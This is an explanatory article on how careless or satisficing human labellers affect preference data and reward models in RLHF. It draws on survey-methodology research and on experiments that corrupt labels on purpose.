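# Low-Effort Labelling and Satisficing in Human Preference Data for Reward Models

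## How preference labels are collected and what counts as low effort

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgement. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which one is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. They use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response, and then use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on the people who judge the responses, called labellers (or annotators or raters in many papers), to read them. Some labellers click through without reading, or settle for an answer that is good enough to move on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Their labels look the same in the data as careful ones.

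MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In one comparison, the prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The labeller picks a response or declares a tie, and after picking one marks it as significantly or only slightly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 189 people recruited through Prolific did this work, labelling an average of 225 examples each. Judging the necklace pair properly requires reading about 400 words, but a labeller can click a button in a second without reading them, and the dataset stores the same kind of entry either way. Where a job pays by the item, clicking quickly also earns more per hour.

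The answer options differ between projects. Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare models for free, offers four: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale. An even number of points rules out ties, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF.

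NVIDIA required a firmer choice from labellers than most. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labellers first scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing. A seventh option covered pairs in which neither response was valid. The form had no tie option because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers and make labellers look harder at small differences. But a labeller who reads both responses closely and finds them equally good must still favour one. If they default to the left-hand verdict in such cases, their record starts to resemble that of someone who reads neither response.

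### From choices to a reward model

Each comparison leaves a small record: the prompt, the two responses and the choice. To turn a pile of such records into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

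Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73% and a two-point lead to 88%, along an S-shaped curve (the logistic curve, written σ) that approaches 100% without reaching it. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the whole dataset. Suppose the model currently scores response 1 two points higher than response 2. A label for response 1 incurs a loss of 0.13, and a label for response 2 incurs a loss of 2.13. The gradient on the scores is also about seven times as large for the second label. This larger effect is appropriate if the labeller has spotted an error, but a label for response 2 chosen at random has the same effect, because the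 formula has no term for who made the choice or how.

Developers often discard strength ratings at this stage. Lambert notes that they reduced even the eight-point verdicts to a binary signal. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the ratings. In one variant, they multiplied the loss by the strength of the overall verdict, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 91.5 for the plain formula, so the strength labels carried useful information in that dataset. The same weighting would also give more influence to a labeller who chooses the extreme rating out of habit, unless averaging over several labellers dilutes that influence.

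### The effort-rate model

Bradley-Terry describes a labeller who always reads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, allow for one who sometimes doesn't. In their model the labeller judges a comparison with care with probability η, the effort rate, and in that case chooses response 1 with probability p. The rest of the time the labeller flips a coin. Adding up the two routes gives

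P(labeller chooses response 1) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

In this formula, p is the share of the whole population that would prefer response 1, and the model treats one careful labeller as a random draw from that population. Lower effort moves the probability of choosing response 1 towards 50%. If p is 0.9, a labeller with η = 1 chooses response 1 in 90% of cases, one with η = 0.8 in 82%, one with η = 0.5 in 70%, and one who never reads in 50%.

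Factors other than effort also affect this rate. A rate of 70% could come from a half-hearted labeller on pairs where 90% of people agree, or from a fully careful one on pairs where 70% do. When p is one half, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of η. Liu and colleagues estimated p for four public preference datasets, and in one of them, PKU, most values lay near one half, so careful and careless labellers look statistically alike on such data.

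Treating low-effort labels as coin flips is a shaky assumption, because many low-effort labellers press the same button every time. Someone who just wants to finish has no reason to produce a random-looking sequence, which takes more effort. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) make a similar assumption in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, where they simulate apathetic visitors to Chatbot Arena by assigning random votes. They concede that nobody has studied how average visitors to such sites behave.

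Liu and colleagues assume that a labeller who isn't reading picks the left-hand response half the time. More generally, if b is the chance of picking left without reading, the overall chance of picking left is ηp + (1 − η)b, where η is the chance that the labeller reads and p is the chance of picking left after reading. A labeller who never reads and always presses left has η = 0 and b = 1, and produces 100 lefts over 100 comparisons, where the coin-flip version predicts about 50. If the platform shuffles which response goes on which side, those 100 lefts will favour the better response about half the time, as coin flips would, but the labeller's record could be mistaken for strong conviction.

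Totals for a whole dataset rarely show what kind of behaviour produced them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that labellers may have a position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where or when it appears. A few labellers who always chose Response 2 would also raise its share.

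The model also simplifies by using the same η for all of a labeller's comparisons, but a tired person might well read the 53-word response and skim the 356-word one.

### When a label carries no information

A label is uninformative if the probability of each choice does not depend on the prompt or the responses. In the notation above, the labeller presses left with a fixed probability b. The coin-flipper (b = ½) and the labeller who always presses left (b = 1) both produce uninformative labels.

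The effort behind a label is separate from whether the label is informative. A labeller who glances at the screen and picks the longer response makes little effort, but the choice may change with the pair shown, so the label carries information. That information is about length, which is probably not what the developer wanted to pay for. A labeller can also read two long answers to an unfamiliar legal question with full attention, find no basis for a view, and guess, which produces an uninformative label despite the effort.

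The definition also covers constant answers. Ten left-hand choices in a row are uninformative only if the labeller would have chosen left however good the right-hand responses were. Low-effort labellers are hard to identify mostly because a dataset records the choices they made, not what they would have chosen if the responses had been different.

### What resembles low effort in the data

**Honest disagreement** is the pattern most commonly mistaken for low effort. Zhang and colleagues found that labellers preferred opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs that received only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. They conclude that individual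 taste explains most disagreement and labeller error explains little. This is plausible for the necklace question, where one reader wants the list of factors and another wants two sentences. But the evidence is a bit weaker than it sounds, because all ten categories describe the prompt or the responses and none covers labellers who weren't reading. If a labeller clicked at random on a pair with very different lengths, the resulting disagreement would be classified under verbosity.

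A study by Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence, because they could be fairly confident that their annotators made an effort. They recruited four computer science undergraduates with a keen interest in the field, gave them unlimited time, and had them rate responses to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Agreement was still poor: the highest of twenty scores was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result shows that low agreement can occur without low effort.

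Filtering labels by agreement removes honest disagreement as well as carelessness. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label each pair and kept the three closest verdicts. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart and the 22% where they averaged zero. Measured agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but it was almost bound to rise because the procedure discards disagreement whatever its cause.

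**Having no opinion** is harder to tell apart from low effort. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no view on the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One labeller rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is unclear what a considered rating of a greeting would be. Of 44 cases in which a labeller gave clearly different scores to identical content, they attributed 25 to non-attitudes.

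They also found that the inconsistencies persist among labellers who pass attention checks and who are consistent on clear-cut items, which is evidence that inattention doesn't explain all of them. Inattention could still explain any single case, because a person who passes an attention check can still set a slider arbitrarily when rating a greeting. They classified inconsistencies largely by content and counted every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude, so a bored labeller and one with no opinion about greetings would have been classified the same way.

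**Misunderstanding the instructions** can produce careful, consistent work that looks wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In an extreme case, a labeller might read the scale backwards and mark the worse response every time. That person would disagree with other labellers more consistently than someone choosing at random, but each label would still depend entirely on the responses. A developer who noticed could reverse these labels and use them, but could not repair uninformative labels this way.

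**A pair with no real difference** gives even good labellers little basis for choosing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, reports repeatedly encountering pairs so ambiguous or subjective that trained labellers could not confidently say which response was better. For these pairs, p is near one half and a careful choice is close to a guess. Zhao and colleagues consider such votes often indistinguishable from apathetic ones, but they object to calling them noise, since a developer can infer from an even split that two models perform about equally well. The labels are also informative in the sense defined above, because the careful labeller would have chosen firmly if one response had been plainly worse.

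Two responses can differ even when they get the same score on a coarse scale. Labellers still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

### What is public in 2026

Lambert describes contracts with data vendors that might run for six weeks, with a batch of labels delivered each week and a small contract costing about $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases (OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF). Buyers expect to discard more data from early batches than from later ones because of poor quality, which may come from careless labellers or from instructions that nobody can follow yet.

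Developers keep most preference labels private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He adds that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers, and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to the index revising its criteria and adding companies between the two editions.

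Some public datasets come with much more detail about how they were labelled. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons from Meta. It reports hourly pay of $28 to $90 (depending on education and country), a training phase, attention tests, and human audits of the explanations that labellers wrote. The released data also shows which comparisons came from the same labeller, with a median of 67 comparisons for each of the 3,603 labellers. Anthropic's older HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but does not show which comparisons came from whom, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether one of them pressed the same button all day.

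## Why people give merely acceptable answers

Survey researchers studied careless answers long before reward models existed, and their main explanation goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist. In 1956 Simon contrasted optimising, which means looking for the best option, with satisficing, which means taking one that is good enough. For example, someone selling a house cannot wait for every possible offer, so they decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. This is often a sensible way to choose when time and information are limited.

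Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought the idea of satisficing into survey research in 1987, and Krosnick developed it into a theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). He proposes that when the best answer to a question would take a lot of mental effort, some respondents give a satisfactory one instead. Unlike a house seller, who loses money by accepting an offer too early, a respondent who stops too early loses nothing, and the researcher gets a worse answer. A labeller is in much the same position as the respondent, since their answer only has to be good enough to bring up the next comparison.

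### From reading to clicking

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe four steps in answering an attitude question. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to reach a judgement, and choose an answer. Comparing two AI responses takes similar steps. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet. The labeller has to understand the question and both responses, recall what they know about the drugs and the guidelines on medical advice, weigh, for example, a more accurate response against a clearer one, and click their choice.

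Krosnick distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps, but carelessly. *Response quality in nonprobability and probability-based online panels* (Cornesse and Blom, 2020) gives the example of someone who reads a question but skips the instructions that come with it. A labeller who has stopped consulting the guidelines does the same. In strong satisficing, people skip recall and judgement and pick an answer that will seem reasonable. On the ibuprofen pair, a weak satisficer might skim both responses, notice that one recommends asking a pharmacist, and choose it. A strong satisficer might choose the left-hand response without forming a view of either.

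Krosnick's account of survey respondents fits labelling only loosely at the first step, taking in the question. Most survey questions are a sentence or two long, so even a strong satisficer has probably understood what was asked. A labeller may have to read several hundred words before judging anything, and this reading takes up much of the time. Labellers therefore save the most by skipping the reading, which Krosnick's respondents have little reason to skip.

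It is also unclear how much satisficing is deliberate. Krosnick describes respondents as compromising their standards to save energy, which sounds deliberate. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts et al., 2019), a systematic review of later research, points out that psychologists attribute many mental shortcuts to fast, involuntary thinking. A labeller who always prefers the response with bullet points may sincerely believe that they are comparing the content, so asking them to try harder might change nothing.

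### Difficulty, ability and motivation

Krosnick names three causes of satisficing: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts and colleagues write his proposal as a ratio:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is better read as a tendency than as a literal probability. Difficulty includes unclear wording, demands on memory and complex judgements. Ability covers general mental skill, knowledge of the subject and whether the person already has an opinion. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to them, whether they think the survey is worthwhile, whether anyone will hold them to account, and how long they have been answering.

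The causes multiply in this formula, so the effect of each depends on the others, which statisticians call an interaction. If ability and all the weights equal 1, halving motivation from 1 to ½ raises the ratio from 1 to 2 on an easy task with difficulty 1, but from 3 to 6 on a task three times as difficult. The second increase is three times as large. If the causes were added instead, the same loss of motivation would have the same effect on both tasks.

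### Krosnick's predictions in a pairwise task

Krosnick lists the shortcuts he expects from people who satisfice. He was writing about questionnaires, and some of these shortcuts apply to pairwise preferences better than others.

A survey respondent may pick the first answer on a list that roughly fits. Similarly, a labeller may read response 1, find nothing wrong with it and choose it without opening response 2. The survey answer is at least roughly true of the respondent, but knowing that response 1 is acceptable doesn't tell us which response is better.

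Labels of this kind still carry some information, but right-hand choices carry more than left-hand ones. Suppose 80% of responses are acceptable, and the labeller considers the right-hand response only when the left-hand one is unacceptable. They will choose the left-hand response 80% of the time. It will be the only acceptable response in a fifth of those cases, whereas the right-hand response will be the only acceptable one in four fifths of the cases where they choose it. A developer who saw only the 80% figure might attribute it to position bias and discard all the labels, including the more informative right-hand choices.

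**Agreeing.** Some respondents say yes to whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. A comparison contains no statement to agree with, so this prediction mostly fails to carry over. It would return if a developer showed labellers a verdict suggested by another model and asked them to confirm it. (Krosnick also predicts a preference for the status quo in questions about policy change, which has no obvious counterpart either.)

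**Not differentiating between items.** Straight-lining is when a respondent rates a grid of statements by ticking the same column all the way down. The closest match in preference data is a form like NVIDIA's, where labellers score each response on several qualities and could give a 4 for everything. Pressing the left-hand button every time is harder to explain as a real preference if the platform shuffles the sides, because "left" refers to a different response each time. A respondent who ticks "agree" in every row could sincerely agree with every statement, since the column's meaning stays the same.

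Survey researchers do not fully agree on how to classify straightlining. Roberts and colleagues list it under strong satisficing. In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) read Krosnick as saying that a respondent may either decide on one answer before reading anything or skim the items and choose a rating that roughly fits them all. In the second case, the answers reflect the grid as a whole, though not its individual rows.

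**Saying "don't know".** In preference labelling, the natural counterpart to a survey's "don't know" is a tie. But "don't know" expresses no judgement, whereas a labeller who presses "tie" to escape a hard pair falsely records that they judged the two responses equally good.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found in *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality* that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and that people chose it more often late in a survey and when they were making little effort. Leaving the option out did not make the opinions people gave less stable over time. They conclude that offering it may lose some meaningful opinions. This gives some support to NVIDIA's decision to leave out ties. However, a survey respondent who can't choose "no opinion" can draw on a half-formed view of a public issue, while a labeller who hasn't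 read the responses has nothing comparable to draw on.

**Choosing at random.** The effort-rate model assumes that a labeller who isn't reading chooses at random, which Krosnick calls "mental coin-flipping". Few survey researchers have studied this behaviour, and Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, considers the phrase "random responding" misleading because careless people tend to repeat an easy answer.

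### How well the theory has held up

In an early test of the theory, *Satisficing in surveys* (1996), Krosnick, Narayan and Smith argued that several familiar response patterns arise partly because people take shortcuts, and that cues in the question guide which shortcut they take. If this is right, a low-effort labeller will follow whatever cue is easiest to use on the screen, perhaps position, length or formatting. In *Survey Research* (1999), Krosnick presented satisficing as a single explanation for patterns that researchers had long recognised but not understood well.

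Roberts and colleagues checked how the explanation had fared. They searched for work published between 1987 and 2015 and ended up with 141 journal articles that compared the quality of answers between groups or conditions. Of the articles that examined task difficulty, 58 out of 78 reported a significant effect. The figures were 39 out of 57 for motivation and 39 out of 64 for ability. Those totals include effects in the wrong direction, however, and separating the results by type of shortcut gives a more mixed picture:

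| Shortcut | Articles | Effect as predicted | Effect opposite to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring options by their order | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Agreeing | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Not differentiating between items | 37 | 15 | 12 |

The evidence on order and "don't know" clearly favours Krosnick. The evidence on non-differentiation is nearly even, at fifteen against twelve, which is a problem for anyone hoping to identify low-effort labellers by their constant answers. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results may come from differences in how researchers measured the behaviour, or from causes unrelated to effort. Some people also give identical answers because they mean them. The table omits random choice because only two of the 141 articles looked at it.

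The predicted interactions had less support than the separate effects. Sixty-four articles measured at least two of the three causes and so could have tested whether their effects multiply, and 32 of these reported a significant interaction. The actual support may be even weaker, since researchers do not always report that they tested for an interaction and found none.

The causes may multiply even if a study finds no interaction, because interactions need larger samples to detect than separate effects do. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, can also miss them. When the behaviour is rare, it works on nearly a logarithmic scale, where products turn into sums. An analyst could therefore apply it to data that followed Krosnick's ratio exactly and find no interaction.

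A more general weakness of the literature is that very few of the 141 articles measured satisficing directly. Three used respondents' own reports of their effort, six used trap questions, and the rest inferred satisficing from the answers. When the expected pattern did not appear, researchers mostly concluded that nobody had been satisficing in that setting, and did not question the theory. Roberts and colleagues see little interest in trying to falsify it.

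### What happens with experience

Labellers do the same task repeatedly, so the most relevant survey evidence comes from panels, which survey the same people many times. *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time* (Schonlau and Toepoel, 2015) uses data from the LISS panel, in which roughly 6,000 to 10,000 Dutch people complete online surveys every month for 15 euros an hour. Some of the questionnaires were repeated unchanged every year for six or seven years.

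Schonlau and Toepoel chose six grids on which a thoughtful person would be unlikely to straight-line, or give the same answer to every item. One asked how much confidence people had in each of 16 institutions, on an 11-point scale. In the first year 1.0% of respondents gave all 16 the same rating, and by the fourth year 3.3% did. On another politics grid, the share rose from 1.1% to 4.0% over seven years. Straight-lining roughly doubled or more than doubled on five of the six grids and barely changed on the sixth, which was about health. The panel also answered a short set of evaluation questions after most surveys. Straight-lining on those questions rose for about four years, to around 8%, and then dipped.

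Across both kinds of question, straight-lining rose with experience for at least three years. The annual grids came a year apart, so tiredness within one sitting can't explain the rise. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest that the novelty of belonging to a panel wears off and people answer tedious questions less carefully. That would be a fall in motivation, which they did not measure. They found no meaningful interactions in their regressions, which included education and age alongside experience. But an earlier study they cite found experienced and inexperienced panellists equally likely to straight-line.

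One exception was a grid about income, where straight-lining rose for four years and then fell. Over the same period, the share of people leaving the grid blank rose from 6% to about 18%, so respondents appear to have swapped one shortcut for another. Something similar could happen on a labelling platform that penalised constant answers, since alternating left and right takes almost as little effort.

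The Dutch figures are a poor guide to how quickly labellers might become less careful. LISS included its evaluation questions in 62 of 78 months, whereas a labeller may judge hundreds of pairs for a single project. Labellers might tire much sooner, or they might stay careful for longer if they expect to lose the job for careless work.

### Having nothing to report

Sometimes people have no better answer to give, even with more effort, so satisficing cannot explain their answers. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews studies of American voters in the 1950s which found that many people thought about politics in far less depth than democratic theory supposed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse drew a more radical conclusion from interviewing the same people more than once. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, he found that answers on several issues correlated so weakly over time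 that many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to measure. They had still given answers, now called non-attitudes, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

People can give merely acceptable answers while paying full attention. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* opens with a message from a respondent who had answered "don't know" to a question and then met it again a few pages later without that option. The respondent called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid". Someone who notices a repeated question and complains about it is probably paying attention. An attentive labeller who can only guess about an unfamiliar legal question is in the same position.

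Leiner distinguishes people who are unwilling to give a valid answer from people who are unable to. He adds that answers from the second group often reflect a more general attitude. For example, a labeller guessing about a legal question might favour the response with the more confident tone, and would probably do so again on the next pair.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) dispute Converse's reading of changeable answers. They argue that most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first when asked. On this view, a single answer captures only part of what a person thinks. A labeller comparing a blunt, accurate response with a kind, vague one may change their choice from one day to the next because a different merit came to mind first. Unlike labels chosen at random, which are uninformative even when they agree, those two labels would help a developer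 judge how closely matched the responses were.

The effort-rate model cannot distinguish a labeller who reads every pair but guesses on the 30% where they have no view from one who guesses on 30% of pairs without reading them. Both produce the same record on average, so the estimate of η would be 0.7 for both, even though the first labeller made a full effort.

### What has been measured on labellers

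Most of the evidence in this section comes from surveys, so applying it to labellers is an inference. A partial exception is a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, which tested whether personal characteristics predict who will rate the harmfulness of prompts inconsistently. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation, though small effects remain possible.

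This fits a finding from a survey panel. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* reports that particular age and education groups showed particular kinds of satisficing when the researchers pooled all the surveys, but that the pattern did not hold from one survey to the next. Both results are evidence against treating low effort as a fixed trait of certain kinds of people, but neither directly tests Krosnick's causes in preference labelling. Inconsistency is also an imperfect measure of satisficing, because a labeller who rates everything at 50 is perfectly consistent.

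### One long comparison, paid by the item

Suppose a prompt asks why a database query is slow, and two 900-word responses explain how to fix it. Both read well, but one recommends an index that won't help. A labeller is paid $5 per comparison. Reading both responses and testing the code takes 20 minutes, so a labeller who does this earns $15 an hour, while one who skims them in two minutes earns $150 an hour.

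All three of Krosnick's causes are present. The task is difficult because the deciding error is in one line out of hundreds. It also requires knowledge of databases, a kind of ability that survey research has rarely studied. Of the 64 articles on ability in the review, 36 used highest level of education and only four used knowledge of the subject. The pay rule reduces motivation, and the setting probably does too. *Telephone Versus Face-to-Face Interviewing* reports more satisficing among people interviewed by phone than among those interviewed in person, and a labeller usually works alone at a screen. Only four of the 141 articles examined incentives, so the part of the theory that matters most for paid labelling is among the least studied.

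If the causes do multiply one another's effects, better pay for careful work should reduce satisficing most on pairs like this one and among labellers who know little about databases. The evidence for such interactions is mixed, so this hypothesis should be tested before spending money on it. Even if it holds, labellers who cannot read the code will often still be guessing, only more slowly.

Three labellers comparing two proposed fixes could all choose the left-hand response for different reasons. One skimmed it and liked its headings, another chose without looking at either response, and the third spent 20 minutes on the pair and could not tell which fix would work. Paying by the hour might change what the first two do, but the third needs a different pair or a button for reporting that they can't judge this one.

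## What low-effort labels do to a reward model

A labeller who doesn't read the responses still has to choose one, and might choose at random, press the same button every time, or go by something visible at a glance, such as length. These habits damage a reward model in different ways, and collecting more labels makes up for only some of the damage.

### Random choices

Suppose 80% of careful labellers would prefer response 1, and labellers judge 70% of comparisons carefully and flip a coin for the rest. The effort-rate formula gives response 1 a share of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share q corresponds to a score gap of ln(q / (1 − q)), so the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Response 1 still gets the higher score, because coin flips pull every share towards 50% but never past it.

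Random labels shrink large gaps between responses the most. If 30% of labels are coin flips, 15% of all labels go to response 2 even when every careful labeller prefers response 1, so neither response's share can exceed 85%.

| Careful labellers who prefer response 1 | Score gap with full effort | Share of labels at η = 0.7 | Score gap at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.90 |
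| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

When one response contains a dangerous error, careful labellers might agree almost unanimously, as with the 99% pair. If all labellers make full effort, the score gap for that pair is more than three times the gap for the 80% pair. The coin flips reduce this ratio to less than two, so training on these scores penalises the dangerous error too lightly compared with smaller faults.

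Coin flips also increase the number of labels that a developer needs. They multiply a response's lead over an even split by η, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. The developer therefore needs about 1/η² times as many labels, which is roughly twice as many at η = 0.7. This estimate is most accurate for close pairs. For the 80% pair the multiple is about 2.6, because labels that split 71 to 29 also vary more than labels that split 80 to 20.

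This assumes equal effort on every topic. Suppose labellers take care over 90% of chat comparisons but only 40% of code comparisons. A pair that 80% of careful labellers would decide the same way then gets a score gap of 1.21 if it is about chat and 0.49 if it is about code. A developer could roughly offset a uniform loss of effort by scaling up all the scores, but no single scaling factor would correct both topics.

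If labellers take more care on some tasks than on others, the reward model can reverse their ranking of two responses. Suppose careful labellers value correctness at 1.39 points and friendliness at 1 point, so a correct but curt response scores higher than a friendly but wrong one. If the reward model learns about correctness from the code comparisons and about friendliness from the chat comparisons, it gives them weights of 0.49 and 0.89. It then scores the friendly, wrong response 0.40 points higher. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the model adds the two qualities together. But Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing on difficult tasks, so labellers may well take less care over code than over chat.

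### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can study the effect of careless labels by corrupting a dataset on purpose. They usually report the share of labels that are wrong. If careful labels are always right and careless ones are coin flips, which are wrong half the time, then an effort rate of η means that a share (1 − η)/2 of the labels are wrong. For example, an effort rate of 0.7 corresponds to 15% wrong labels.

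In an early experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*) treated a large reward model's verdicts as the truth, made between 5% and 50% of them wrong, and trained a small language model on the result. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's. While fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, the error rate expected if labellers read one comparison in ten and guessed on the rest.

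The dilution calculation helps explain why the losses accelerate. Going from no wrong labels to 10% multiplies the number of labels a developer needs by about 1.6, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by four. However, Gao and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so their results apply to reward models only indirectly.

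They also estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in common preference datasets are noisy. They count a label as noisy whenever it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's judgement. Some of those disagreements will be honest, so the estimate shouldn't be treated as a rate of low-effort labelling.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels in that model and at about 33% in one with 2 billion parameters. For small gaps, the dilution formula predicts halving at 25%. The 33% figure is less certain because Wu read it off a fitted curve and trained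 no models with between 30% and 50% of labels swapped.

Accuracy may also look steadier than it is. Wu measured it against HH's own labels, and when 50 people relabelled pairs from the dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Errors in the test labels make any measured fall in accuracy smaller, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss a lot of careless labelling.

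*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a small loss of accuracy. A reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained without label noise and 80.4% when trained with 25% random label noise. A model trained entirely on random labels scored 53.2%, close to chance. Accuracy on safety questions fell less than average, perhaps because most people agree on them and random labels rarely outnumber a large majority.

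Wu also tested how well the corrupted models could pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, using the uncorrupted reward model to score the picks. The picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than a random choice. The scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks still rose with the number of candidates, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation. Any scoring rule would show such a rise, though, since the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight.

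The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Wu swapped every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences. Random labels throughout the dataset reversed 44%, while swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. If labellers satisfice mostly on difficult pairs, their errors will fall where they do the most harm. But a labeller who guesses gets about half of those pairs right, whereas Wu swapped them all, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from guessing.

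Random votes can also change how models rank. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and followed three models. Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st. Random votes at this rate should shrink every lead without reversing it, but Llama-2-13b overtook Mistral-7b, probably because there were too few votes. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so a few hundred random votes could easily move a model past close rivals.

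### The same button every time

If the platform randomizes which response appears on the left, an annotator who always picks the left one will pick the better response about half the time, as someone flipping a coin would. A Bradley-Terry reward model can't learn a preference for the left, because it scores each response separately and its input doesn't include the side. The results for coin flips therefore also apply to these labels.

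People who always press the same side bias the comparison if the models are not evenly split between left and right. If a stronger model's responses tend to appear on the right, people who always press right exaggerate its lead, and people who always press left understate it. Either habit can also create a lead between equally good models. Suppose one of two such models supplies the right-hand response in 60% of comparisons, and 30% of labels come from people who always press right. If the other labels split evenly, that model wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53% of the comparisons. The reward model will learn to favour whatever distinguishes that model's style, and collecting more labels the same way will make the false lead look more certain.

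Labellers who always press the same button also do more harm than labellers who choose at random when several people label the same pair with the responses in the same order. Suppose only one of three labellers reads the responses, and that person picks the better one 80% of the time. If the other two choose at random, the majority favours the better response 65% of the time. If they both always press left, the majority always favours the left response, which is better only half the time. Those two also agree on every pair, so a filter that keeps pairs with high agreement would tend to keep their labels.

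Labellers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred Response 2 more often than Response 1, by 5.1 percentage points. Response 2 may have come from stronger models, or labellers may have had a position bias, which Wang and colleagues think may be a recency bias towards the response read last. A gap of roughly this size could also appear if about one labeller in twenty always chose Response 2 and the other labels were balanced.

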